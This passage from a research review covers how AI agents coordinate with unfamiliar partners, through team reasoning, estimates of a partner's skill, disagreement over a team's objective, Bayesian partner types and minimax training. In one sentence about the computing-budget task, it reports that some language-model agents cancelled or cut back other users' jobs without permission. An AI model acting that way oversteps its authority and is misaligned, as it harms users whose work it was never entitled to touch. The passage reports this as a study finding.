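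The reply is sound, but the agent still has to find out what *e* is. Suppose half of all partners fail 10 per cent of the time and the other half fail 70 per cent. An agent that knows only the average, 40 per cent, earns an average of 6 whether it relies on its partner or acts alone. An agent that can tell the two kinds apart earns 9 by relying on the first kind and 6 by acting alone with the second, for an average of 7.5.

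In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that seems to make this distinction. It practised in thousands of randomly generated kitchens with partners at different stages of training. It also had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal activity how well trained its partner was. Their accuracy was better than chance and improved as the game went on.

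In one situation they examined, the agent holds an onion. With a well-trained partner, it usually drops the onion in the nearest pot, which is efficient if the partner brings another. With a barely trained partner, it tends to carry the onion to a different pot and complete a soup by itself. With 73 human participants, the agent scored higher than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, although it had never trained in the kitchens they used. It's less clear how much of that success comes from judging skill. Zhang and colleagues accept that the agent picks up a partner's general skill level but not its specific intentions.

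A designer could instead build a model of imperfect partners into the agent. Models of bounded rationality often assume that a partner takes an action worth *Q* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*). Off-belief learning uses the same formula for its own actions. If doing its part is worth 10 to the partner and failing is worth 0, the partner fails about 12 per cent of the time at *T* = 5 and about 40 per cent at *T* = 25. The model needs hardly any data because the designer has to estimate only *T*.

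Its weakness is that people depart from the best plan by moving slowly, standing still, or wanting something slightly different, rather than by making random mistakes. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and picks up only tomatoes. A Fictitious Co-Play agent whose training partners all made onion soup spoils this person's tomato soup.

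A more detailed model can fail badly if it is slightly wrong. Carroll and colleagues gave a planner an exact model of the human stand-in, and the planner performed well. When they gave it the other imitation program as its model, the pair often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing. This happened partly because, to keep the planning manageable, they had made both players always choose the same action in the same situation.

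The error rate may also change, because people learn. In the Hanabi study by Siu and colleagues, scores were higher in the second set of three games than in the first, probably because people had adapted their play. In Overcooked, people worked out which route an inflexible self-play agent would take and kept out of its way. Carroll and colleagues' human-model agent couldn't take advantage of people's ability to adapt, because it had trained with an imitation program that never adapted. A team reasoner would have to compare plans by how well the partner could learn to perform them, which requires more than a single value of *e*.

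Finally, both partners need roughly the same estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a person thinks they fail 20 per cent of the time, while the agent thinks it is 50 per cent. The person expects relying on them to earn 8, so they get ready to do their part, but the agent expects it to earn 5 and works alone. Although they want the same thing and reason in the same way, the agent keeps walking past the onions the person puts on the counter.

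## Partners who disagree about who is on the team or what it wants

An agent can judge its partner's abilities correctly but be wrong about who the partner thinks is on the team or what it thinks the team wants. Gold and Sugden's schema starts from a group and an objective. If two agents start from different ones, they can fail to coordinate even though both reason correctly.

### A team of two or a team of three

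Agents A and B each choose X or Y. Their choices also affect C, a bystander who has nothing to choose:

| | A gets | B gets | C gets | Total for A and B | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both choose X** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| **Both choose Y** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| **They choose differently** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose agents A and B each choose X or Y, and everyone gets nothing unless they choose the same option. A counts only itself and B as the team, while B also counts C, and each tries to maximise its team's total. By A's count, X is worth 10 and Y is worth 8, so A picks X. By B's count, X is worth 10 and Y is worth 12, so B picks Y. Their choices don't match, so everyone gets nothing, including C, whose welfare was B's reason for picking Y. Either agent would rather have matched on the other's option.

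More careful optimisation doesn't help, because neither agent has miscalculated. More training or a longer search would only make A surer of X and B surer of Y. They would do better if each tossed a coin, since they would then match half the time and average 2.25 each.

Neither agent's conclusion strictly follows, because the schema requires common knowledge of the group and its objective. But each agent finds a single best plan, just as it would with a partner that agreed with it, so it can't detect the disagreement from its own calculation. By contrast, it can detect a tie between two plans.

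Learning about the disagreement doesn't guarantee that the agents will coordinate either. Even if each knows how the other counts, they mismatch if both insist (A picks X and B picks Y) or if both give way (A picks Y and B picks X). By A's count, X is the better choice if the probability that B picks X is above 4/9, but A can't work out that probability, just as a player can't in Hi-Lo. Team reasoning solves Hi-Lo because both players rank the same outcome first, whereas A and B rank different outcomes first.

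One could also describe this as a disagreement about the objective. B might accept that only A and B are on the team but think that the team should look after C, and the numbers would be the same. Gold and Sugden assume that people who identify with a group want to promote its members' combined interests, so changing who is in the group usually changes the objective too.

### The largest total or the fairest split

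Now suppose A and B agree that they are the whole team but disagree about its objective. One joint plan gives A 9 and B 3, another gives them 5 each, and they get nothing if they follow different plans. A wants the largest total, so it follows the first plan, which is worth 12 instead of 10. B wants the smaller share to be as large as possible, so it follows the second plan, where that share is 5 instead of 3. Because their choices don't match, both get nothing, which is the worst outcome under either objective.

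This can happen even when the two objectives are close. Suppose each designer adds up the payoffs but counts B's payoff *w* times as much as A's. The plans tie when *w* is 2, because 9 + 3 × 2 and 5 + 5 × 2 are both 15. A designer who sets *w* at 1.9 values the plans at 14.7 and 14.5, and one who sets it at 2.1 values them at 15.3 and 15.5. Both designers are nearly indifferent, but their agents choose different plans and get nothing. Designers with weights of 0.5 and 1.5 disagree more, but their agents both follow the first plan. Coordination depends only on whether the two objectives select the same plan.

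Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, found the same kind of failure in trained agents. In one of their games, two agents move around a grid where coins appear in pairs. They must step on one coin together to collect it, and only one of them can collect the other coin. Always taking the joint coin gives the largest total, but one agent benefits more from it. An objective that penalises inequality therefore lets the worse-off agent sometimes take a coin of its own.

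Stastny and colleagues trained some agents to maximise the total and others to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality. They scored pairs on a scale where 0 means no cooperation and 1 means the best possible result by one of the two objectives. Separately trained agents with the same objective scored 0.82 or 0.95, depending on the objective. Agents with different objectives scored 0.92 in one arrangement of roles and only 0.12 in the other. The agents punished partners that stopped cooperating, and sometimes mistook a partner's pursuit of another reasonable objective for a refusal to cooperate. That may explain the 0.12, since an agent that cares only about the total would punish a worse-off partner for taking its own coin.

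Agents can also end up with conflicting aims when nobody has chosen an objective for the group. Stastny and colleagues trained agents on a repeated game with another method, which has no explicit group objective. The two players could follow a plan that gave them 4 and 1 or a plan that gave them 2 each. Some runs settled on the first plan and others on the second, and agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Agents trained the same way did cooperate across runs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate.

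### Istrate's objection

Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, objects that the theory of team reasoning leaves almost completely open which objective a team ought to have. In Bacharach's version of the theory, which Istrate discusses, the only condition is that the objective must rank one outcome above another if it is at least as good for every member and better for some.

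This condition guarantees that the team's best outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome gives one member more without giving another less. But Istrate points out that one can write a team objective to justify any Pareto-optimal outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, each player might get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If the team's objective counts the second player's payoff ten times as much as the first's, mutual cooperation is worth 22, but the team gets 30 if the first player cooperates and the second defects. A team reasoner in the first player's position should therefore cooperate and let the second player take advantage.

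Istrate accepts that teams sometimes sacrifice one member's interests for another's, as parents may for a child. But Istrate wants to describe players who choose the action that would be best if everyone did the same, and finds team reasoning too permissive for that purpose. Because the theory is so permissive, two designers can follow it faithfully and still write incompatible objectives.

One reply is that a team objective should treat the team's members symmetrically, as Gold and Sugden assume when they apply the theory to the Prisoner's Dilemma. This rules out the tenfold weight. However, maximizing the total and maximizing the smaller share both treat members symmetrically, so A and B still disagree about (9, 3) and (5, 5). Symmetry helps more when the game is symmetric. Stastny and colleagues note that if the plans were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), then under every impartial objective the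 players should toss a coin that both can see.

Istrate suggests replacing the open-ended objective with specific rules that a computer can apply efficiently, such as maximising the total or maximising the smallest share. These rules can conflict. In one of Istrate's examples, maximising the total selects a plan worth (6, 1), while maximising the smallest share selects one worth (3, 2). A short list of rules gives designers fewer ways to disagree, but they still have to choose the same one.

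They also have to settle who is on the team before they can apply even the Pareto condition. In the first example, if only A and B are on the team, the condition rules out Y because X gives both of them more. If C is on the team too, both plans are Pareto-optimal.

### Same aim, different teams

In shared-reward learning, the designer determines who is on a team by choosing whose rewards to pool. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, varied the teams in a game called Cleanup. Six agents share a river and an orchard. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks, but apples grow only if the river is clean enough, and cleaning earns nothing. The researchers divided the agents into one team of six, two teams of three, three teams of two, or no teams, and gave each teammate the average of its team's rewards.

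Without teams, hardly anyone cleaned the river and few apples grew. Both arrangements with smaller teams earned more in total than the single team of six, even though all members of the single team had the same interests. In the single team, most often four agents cleaned and two picked apples, while in the arrangements with smaller teams, typically two cleaned and four picked. With three teams of two, this meant that one team did no cleaning and relied on the others to do it.

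In a second experiment, 30 agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners and knew only each partner's team. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and gave its partner a benefit. With five teams of six and a benefit of 2, agents cooperated with teammates and defected against everyone else. With a benefit of 5, they learned to cooperate with outsiders too, although this brought their own team no reward in that round. An observer therefore cannot always tell from how an agent treats others which team its reward covers.

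Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, replaced all-or-nothing membership with a set of weights that they call a credo. Each agent learns from the reward

ψ × (its own reward) + φ × (its team's average) + ω × (everyone's average)

where the three weights add up to 1. They tried 21 combinations in Cleanup, with three teams of two and eight training runs for each combination. Agents that put all the weight on themselves did worst. Agents that put 0.2 on themselves and 0.8 on everyone earned 33 per cent more than agents that put all of it on everyone. With 0.2 on themselves and 0.8 on their team, they earned 30 per cent more.

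A group can earn more when its members' rewards depend less on the group's total. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) traces this to how agents learn from a pooled reward, and proves that the reward contains less information about any one agent's actions as the team grows. An agent that picks an apple adds 1/2 to the reward of a team of two but only 1/6 to that of a team of six, where the actions of five others also affect the reward. Some pooling is still useful in Cleanup, because it lets an agent that cleans the river share in the apples its teammates pick. Teams of two or four earned the most there. In a team of six, two agents ended up cleaning the same stretch of river.

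None of this tests what happens when agents disagree. In each run of the credo experiments, all the agents had the same fixed weights and learned together. In *Learning to Learn Group Alignment*, Radke and Tilbury (2023) later let teammates adjust their weights separately. In preliminary tests, agents that started with poorly chosen weights found better ones, but they too could adapt to each other during training.

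The experiments give designers a practical reason to base the reward on a narrower team than the one they care about. Two designers who both want the most apples for all six agents might still choose different teams or weights because their agents learn differently. If those agents later met, they could have different team models despite their designers' shared aim.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

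Agents built on language models often get their objectives from users' requests. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent that served several users with a group of agents that each served one user. It tested five models in 77 scenarios where the users had to share a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Each user had their own goal, and nobody gave the agents a common one.

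The single agent outperformed the separate agents in all four settings, even when the separate agents could message each other. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5. The first two rows give the value achieved as a percentage of the best possible plan. The third gives the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs.

| Shared resource | One agent for all users | One agent per user |
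|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% |
| **Release queue** | 92% | 81% |
| **Clinic calendar** | 84% | 71% |

In the group orders and bookings, one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Many of the failures had causes other than the separate agents' different goals, and the single agent also had the advantage of seeing every request. In the computing task with Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that did anything at all fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.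 Opus 5 agents then honoured the request 73.1 per cent of the time, compared with 45.5 per cent in reruns without the check.

The release queue comes closest to a disagreement about the objective. Four users each wanted their own code merged before a deadline, but there was not enough time to merge it all. Separate agents merged the more valuable of two pieces of code first only 19 to 49 per cent of the time, compared with 97 to 100 per cent for the single agent. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a lead agent that announced which item to drop. The team reached 97 per cent of the best possible value, more than the single agent. Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priority order alone. The test covered only three scenarios, but it suggests that a shared ranking can be enough to coordinate agents that still work for different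 users.

Paliskara and colleagues had to choose a group objective themselves to score the results. In the computing task, they chose the total value of the finished work. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission, and runs in which agents did this usually scored higher. A user whose job was cancelled might have preferred a different objective.

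### Declaring, asking and compromising

When the designers can talk beforehand, they can give their agents the same ranking, as the release manager's order did. Strangers can't rely on a shared ranking. In the first example, it helps little if A and B only declare whom they count as the team, because they still don't know which of them will give way. Declaring a plan is more useful. If A announces that it will choose X, and B believes it, B expects 10 by its own count if it matches A and nothing if it doesn't. A has no reason to lie, since it would also lose from a mismatch. The agents could also let a coin that both can see decide between the two plans. That is worth 9 on average by A's count and 11 by B's, only 1 less than each agent's favourite plan.

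An agent can also ask its partner. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B counts C. If A picks X without asking, it can expect 5 by its own count. If it asks first and matches B's answer, it can expect 9, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces A's payoff by less than 4. A needs to ask which option B will choose or how B ranks the outcomes, because B would sincerely answer yes to both "are we a team?" and "do you want what is best for us?" and the agents would still mismatch.

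The answer also has to arrive before anyone acts, and in the group orders it often didn't. More messages don't always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded 81.0 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent for those that could. The agents that couldn't message still had shared patient notes. If there is time, an agent can also infer the objective by watching what its partner does.

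If A can neither ask B nor watch it, A may still be able to choose something that does acceptably under both team models. Suppose there is a third option, Z, which gives A, B and C 3 each whatever B does. Z is worth 6 by A's count and 9 by B's, less than the best outcome by either count. If *r* is the probability that B picks Y, then by A's count X is worth 10(1 − *r*) and Y is worth 8*r*, so Z is the best choice whenever *r* is between 0.4 and 0.75. In the original game, which has no such option, either choice A makes is worth nothing with one of the two possible partners.

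Over repeated encounters, an agent can instead be flexible about the objective. Stastny and colleagues gave some agents a list of acceptable objectives. If one of these agents detects that its partner is following a different objective, it picks again from its list, and it punishes only what it takes to be real defection. In the coin game, the score of the pairing that had earned 0.12 rose to 0.91 when the agent that maximised the total became flexible, and to 0.69 when the other agent did. These agents knew each other's rewards, which strangers usually don't. Flexibility also leaves an agent open to exploitation, because a partner that accepts only one objective will always get its way.

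## Acting on the probability that the partner reasons as a team

A partner may also have no team in mind. It might be a program that follows a fixed routine, or a person who sees the game purely as an individual decision. The schema for team reasoning then yields no conclusion, so Gold and Sugden also set out two weaker versions, which still recommend an action when some players don't identify with the group.

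Both versions distinguish the group, which is everyone whose interests count, from the team, which is the members who identify with the group and reason accordingly. The team objective still covers the payoffs of group members who are not on the team.

### Restricted and circumspect team reasoning

Restricted team reasoning applies when the members know who the non-members are. The members predict what the non-members will do, work out which combination of their own actions is best for the whole group given that behaviour, and each do their part. Gold and Sugden find this idea in Donald Regan's 1980 argument that people should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating and take everyone else's behaviour as given.

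Suppose three players get 3 each if all choose High, 1 each if all choose Low, and nothing otherwise. Two of them are team reasoners, and they know the third is a machine that chooses Low 80 per cent of the time. If the two both choose High, everyone gets 0.6 on average. If they both choose Low, everyone gets 0.8, so they should choose Low. They still need team reasoning to settle on Low, because each would do better with High if it expected the other to choose High.

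In a two-player game, a team reasoner that knows its partner is not a member of the team is a team of one, so it chooses the action that best serves the group's objective given what the partner does. An agent built on the schema now has the rule it lacked for dealing with an older machine that always chooses Low.

Strangers seldom know who is on the team. Circumspect team reasoning handles this uncertainty by assuming that each player is a member with probability ω (omega), independently of the others. A protocol lists an action for every player, but only members follow it. Members find the protocol that gives the highest average value of the team objective, taking the behaviour of non-members into account, and then take the actions it lists for them.

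The premises about common knowledge also change. Members need common knowledge only among themselves, and they needn't know who the other members are. Gold and Sugden compare this to an underground organisation divided into cells, where each recruit takes an oath and learns that all the others took the same one. A recruit knows what any other recruit has sworn, but not whether a particular stranger is a recruit. Designers could create a similar situation by publishing a protocol. An agent built to follow it would know how any other such agent would act, but might not know whether its partner was one.

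People may have some feeling for the value of ω. On Bacharach's theory, someone who comes to see a problem as "ours" also gets a sense of how likely others are to see it that way. An artificial agent has no such sense, so its designer has to estimate ω or let the agent learn it.

### How large ω has to be in Hi-Lo

Take the two-player Hi-Lo game again, where matching on High pays 3 and matching on Low pays 1, and suppose that non-members choose Low 80 per cent of the time. The protocol can have members play High or have them play Low. (A protocol that gives the two players different actions is never the best one.)

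If both players are members, High earns 2 more than Low. If only one is a member, High matches the non-member's choice one time in five, for an expected payoff of 0.6. Low matches it four times in five, for an expected payoff of 0.8, so High earns 0.2 less on average. If neither is a member, the protocol makes no difference because nobody follows it.

Before anyone knows who is a member, the chance that both are is ω² and the chance that exactly one is is 2ω(1 − ω). High is the better protocol if

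2ω² > 0.2 × 2ω(1 − ω)

which is true when ω is above 1/6. Gold and Sugden calculate in this way for the Prisoner's Dilemma, weighing up all the cases from outside.

An agent that is sure of its own membership faces a different calculation. Its partner is a member with probability ω and a non-member with probability 1 − ω, so High is better if

2ω > 0.2(1 − ω)

This is true when ω is above 1/11. The threshold is lower because a pair with exactly one member could have either the agent or its partner as that member. An agent that knows it is a member can rule out the possibility that only its partner is one, which halves the weight of the case where High does worse.

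The two thresholds lead to different choices when ω is between them. If ω is 1/8, for example, a pair drawn at random earns 0.76 on average when members play High and 0.77 when they play Low. An agent that knows it is a member expects 0.90 if members play High and 0.83 if they play Low.

A designer who controls one agent should use 1/11, because the designer has built that agent to reason as a team and so it is always a member. The 1/6 figure suits someone who writes a rule for a whole population without knowing who will adopt it. An example is a standards body, whose rule may be adopted by both machines in an encounter, by one of them or by neither.

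However, both designers have to choose the same threshold. If ω is 1/8 and one designer uses 1/11 while the other uses 1/6, the first designer's agent plays High and the second's plays Low, so the agents get nothing even though both are team reasoners.

### When beliefs leave two plans open

An agent that knows ω still needs team reasoning, because to predict its partner and make the best response it also has to know what members do.

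Suppose ω is 0.5. If members play High, the partner chooses High with probability 0.6, so High is worth 1.8 to the agent and Low 0.4. If members play Low, the partner chooses High with probability 0.1, so High is worth 0.3 and Low 0.9. Either way, a member's best response is to do what other members do, so both plans are equilibria.

High is a best response when the partner chooses it more than a quarter of the time. If members play High, the partner does so with probability 0.2 + 0.8ω, which is above a quarter when ω is above 1/16. Low is always a best response if members play Low. Best-response reasoning therefore settles the matter only when ω is below 1/16:

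| Value of ω | Plans that confirm themselves | Better plan for an agent sure of its membership | Better plan judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/16** | Low | Low | Low |
| **1/16 to 1/11** | High and Low | Low | Low |
| **1/11 to 1/6** | High and Low | High | Low |
| **Above 1/6** | High and Low | High | High |

When ω is 0.5, a circumspect team reasoner compares 1.8 with 0.9 and chooses High. It is comparing plans for all the members, which a best-response reasoner never does. The non-members in this example make Low attractive, but the members still face the original difficulty of Hi-Lo.

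### Partner types and Bayes' rule

To let an agent act on probabilities about its partner, researchers in ad hoc teamwork give it a list of partner types, each a hypothesis about how a partner behaves, and assign each type a probability. As the agent watches its partner, it raises the probability of the types that predicted the partner's actions well. Mirsky and colleagues report that such type-based methods are common and that most of them update the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

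Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, call their version Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination. The name combines the economist John Harsanyi, who introduced types into game theory, with Richard Bellman, whose equation is the basis for planning several steps ahead. Let P(θ) be the probability of type θ before the game and L(H | θ) the probability that a partner of that type would have acted as the agent has observed. The updated probability is

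Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum is over all types on the list. The agent then works out how much each of its actions would earn in the long run against each type, averages these values using the updated probabilities, and takes the best action.

Circumspect team reasoning fits this scheme quite well at first sight. There are two types, members and non-members, and ω is the prior probability of the first. If members always play High, non-members play it 20 per cent of the time and ω starts at 0.5, then after the agent sees its partner choose High once,

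ω = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

The types can come from an expert, from data or from training. PLASTIC, which Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues present in *Making Friends on the Fly*, takes them from teammates the agent has worked with before. In one version, the agent builds a model of each past teammate's behaviour and uses the models to plan. In the other, it learns a separate policy for cooperating with each past team and chooses among these policies as it plays. Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and with seven in simulated soccer. Independent developers had written these teams without trying to make them alike, but the agent found enough similarities to adapt quickly.

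Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested their method in a game where three players collect food on a grid, and some items take several players to lift. The teammates followed simple rules, such as going to the nearest food, or used learning algorithms, and some switched behaviour from time to time. The agent's list contained only rough approximations of these teammates, but the agent still earned more than three times as much per step in completed games as agents that learned about their teammates from scratch. It finished 83 per cent of its games, compared with 73 to 75 per cent for the others. Six people who played the same role finished every game and outscored even a version of the agent that always knew its teammates' types.

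### Why a team reasoner is not an ordinary type

The update to 0.83 relied on the assumption that members play High, but whether they should do so depends on ω. If ω is 0.05, the best protocol has members play Low, so seeing the partner choose High is evidence that it is not a member. An agent therefore has to work out the protocol before it can interpret its partner's choice.

A designer could avoid the problem by writing "plays High" into the description of a member. The agent would then choose High whenever ω is above 1/16, because that is a best response to such a partner. But real circumspect team reasoners would choose Low when ω is between 1/16 and 1/11. If the designer had written "plays Low" instead, the agent would choose Low even if it was sure its partner was a member. So the designer's description, not the agent's reasoning, would determine which of the two plans the agent chose.

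Albrecht and Ramamoorthy allow a type to learn, or to have beliefs about the agent, but the designer still has to write down in advance how the type responds to each history. In practice most types are fixed behaviours, including four of the six classes in the food game. A team reasoner's behaviour comes from the same calculation the agent is trying to complete, so the designer can't describe this type correctly without first solving the agent's problem.

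Having two agents model each other doesn't solve the problem either. Barrett and colleagues note that the reasoning can then become recursive, much like the regress in Hi-Lo. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy show that if all players use their method and each has the others' true types on its list, play converges to a Nash equilibrium. They acknowledge that this equilibrium may be a poor one, and Low-Low in Hi-Lo is an example.

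In repeated play, a small change in ω can change what the agents do. Suppose two circumspect team reasoners play Hi-Lo many times and treat each round as a separate game. Both start with ω at 0.05, so the protocol has them play Low. Each Low is slight evidence that the partner is a member, since members always play Low at this stage and non-members do so only 80 per cent of the time. After three rounds, ω has risen to about 0.093, just above 1/11, so both switch to High and earn 3 a round, even though each has seen the other play only Low.

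If one of them starts at 0.04 instead, it needs four rounds. In the fourth round, it plays Low while the other agent plays High. Each sees its partner do something that, by its own calculation, no member would do, so it concludes that its partner is a non-member and plays Low from then on. They earn 1 a round for the rest of the game because their starting beliefs differed by one percentage point.

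### Wrong priors and changing partners

That example is contrived, but starting beliefs can have lasting effects in ordinary type-based methods too. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs over Policy Types* (2019) compared ten automatic methods for choosing priors and found that priors can significantly affect long-term payoffs. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced this effect and sometimes increased it. The increase may occur because a longer plan carries a mistaken belief further into the future. Even so, Mirsky and colleagues note that designers commonly give all types the same prior probability. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) gives two reasons for this. There is no evidence before the game starts, and a few observations can change the agent's beliefs so quickly that the prior seems hardly to matter.

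Bayes' rule has another weakness. If members always play High and the agent sees its partner choose Low once, ω falls to zero and no later evidence can raise it, even though the partner may have made a mistake or may start to reason as a team later.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's remedy replaces the product of probabilities in L(H | θ) with a weighted sum in which recent actions count more. A single action that a type would never take then lowers that type's probability without eliminating it. They tested this in the food game with a teammate that changed its behaviour every 10 to 20 steps. The agent did as well as one that always knew the teammate's current type, and significantly better than one using the product.

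The ability to recognise changes also helped with people. At a public science exhibition in 2012, 427 visitors played 20-round matches against Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's agent and against a learning algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent won 53.7 per cent of the time and the learning algorithm won 44.0 per cent. The agent's estimates suggest that people changed their pattern every two or three rounds in this game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs earned about the same for themselves. But in over 28 per cent of matches, the agent and the visitor both cooperated in at least half of the last ten rounds, which never happened with the learning algorithm. The agent had no team objective, but its list of types included ones such as "copies your last move", so it could predict that cooperating now would make the visitor more cooperative later.

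A partner may also resemble none of the types on the list. The agent can then add a type built from the partner's own actions, assuming that the partner will act similarly in similar situations. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tried several measures of similarity, and only one worked well. In the three-player game, these added types gave no significant improvement because the types already on the list covered most of what the teammates did. The agent often mistook a learning teammate for one that simply went to the nearest food, but this did little harm because the two behaved much alike.

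### Types that the agent learns

Writing out partner types by hand becomes impractical in a kitchen with many ways to divide the work. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, a method that finds the types automatically. It starts with recorded games between many different artificial agents in a version of Overcooked with two recipes, order deadlines and speed bonuses. A neural network learns to summarise an agent's recent behaviour in a way that helps predict its next task, such as picking up a plate. TALENTS then clusters these summaries, and each cluster serves as a partner type. Finally, it trains one agent to cooperate with simulated partners from every cluster and to adjust its choices to each partner's type.

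When the agent meets a stranger, each cluster predicts the partner's next action. If a cluster gave probability *p* to what the partner actually did, its weight *w* changes in two steps:

w ← w × p^η, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

w ← (1 − α)w + α/K

K is the number of clusters, and η determines how strongly the agent reacts to each observation. When η is 1, the first step is Bayes' rule. The second step gives every cluster a small share of the total weight, so no cluster's weight falls to zero.

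The same rule would fix the update of ω. Suppose there are two types, members always play High, η is 1, and α is 0.1. After the partner plays Low once, ω falls to 0.05 instead of zero. If the partner then plays High twice in a row, ω rises back to about 0.6.

Li and colleagues tested this second step by replacing the partner halfway through a game. Without the step, the agent could not give up its belief about the original partner, and its score dropped noticeably in the second half. They also compared TALENTS with two other methods, using partners that none of the agents had trained with. One method, GAMMA, also generates simulated partners for training but does not sort them into types. The other trains a single agent to do well on average with a pool of partners.

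| Kitchen layout | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single agent trained with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Open** | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| **Hallway** | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| **Ring** | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 28 | 41 | 70 |

TALENTS did worst in Forced Coordination. Li and colleagues suggest that an agent prepared for weak or uncooperative partners is at a disadvantage when each cook must keep strictly to a role. Similarly, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that their agents did worse in a layout of the same name after practising with untrained partners.

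In a study with 119 people in three of the layouts, TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives. Participants also found TALENTS more fluent to work with than the single agent trained with the pool, and trusted it more.

Li and colleagues add that when a partner uses a completely new strategy, the agent should do no worse than if it treated the partner as the most similar known type. But the mathematics behind this claim bounds errors in predicting the partner's actions, and in some tasks a small prediction error can lose a lot of points. In Hi-Lo, an agent chooses Low if it puts the probability that its partner will choose High at 24 per cent, but chooses High if it puts that probability at 26 per cent.

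Ni and colleagues group partners by how well they work together, so agents with compatible plans share a group even if their movements differ. They measure the similarity of two trained pairs by dividing their cross-play score by their self-play scores. In the lever game, two pairs that both use lever four have a similarity of 1, and pairs that use levers four and seven have a similarity of 0. The method trains a specialist agent for each group. It also trains a network for each group, and a general network for all partners, to predict a partner's intentions, such as "drop an onion in the pot". With a stranger, it uses the specialist for the group whose network's predictions are closest to the general network's.

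In six of seven Overcooked layouts, this method did at least as well as a single agent trained with all the partners. It did so in all seven when the cooks could see only part of the kitchen. The advantage grew with the number of training partners. In the game of letters and numbers that Ni and colleagues also used, the single agent did worse as the number of codes in training increased, while the method with specialists continued to do well. Training a single policy with many partners tends to produce behavior that works only tolerably with each of them.

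Identifying the partner correctly doesn't guarantee a high score. A rival method that used Bayes' rule to select a specialist chose the same action as the agent that had trained with the partner more often than Ni and colleagues' method did, but it scored lower on average. Ni and colleagues did not test their method with people, and their evaluation partners had all finished learning. A circumspect team reasoner would be harder to classify, because it might change its plan as its opinion of the agent changed.

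### Preparing for the worst prior

If a designer has no reliable prior, the agent can prepare for the worst one. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, treat training as a contest. The agent tries to raise its expected score, while an opponent adjusts the probabilities of the training partners to lower it:

maximise over policies π the minimum over priors β of Σ β(σ) U(π, σ)

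Each σ is a scenario that specifies how many players are copies of the agent and which partners fill the other places. U is the average score of the copies. The program keeps raising the probability of the scenarios in which the agent does badly. Since the worst prior puts all its weight on the worst scenario, this amounts to maximizing the agent's lowest score.

The agent could instead minimise its largest *regret*, which is the difference between what it scores with a partner and the most it could have scored with that partner. The two aims lead to very different behaviour in Hi-Lo. Suppose that the partner always plays High or always plays Low, and the agent plays High with probability *x*. It earns 3*x* with the first kind of partner and 1 − *x* with the second. Setting *x* to 1/4 maximises its lowest score, guaranteeing 0.75. Its regret is 3 − 3*x* with the first kind and *x* with the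 second, and setting *x* to 3/4 minimises the larger of these.

The contrast is sharper when the possible partners include a copy of the agent. The copy doesn't change the first answer, and two agents that follow it earn only 0.75 together when they could have earned 3. An agent that minimises regret takes account of how much a good partner would have been worth, so it counts the missed 3 and raises *x* to about 0.84.

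Villin and colleagues found a similar difference in a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent that maximised its lowest score trained almost entirely against a partner that always defected, and never learned how to play with one that cooperated. Its largest regret was 9.00, compared with 3.79 for the agent that minimised regret and 4.97 for an agent trained with all scenarios equally likely.

In a cooking game where players see only part of the kitchen, both methods gave better results than the usual alternatives. These are the scores with partners that the agents had not met in training:

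| Training method | Average score | Score with the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximise the lowest score** | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| **Minimise the largest regret** | 172.2 | 65.1 |
| **All training scenarios equally likely** | 151.4 | 33.6 |
| **Self-play** | 117.4 | 6.7 |

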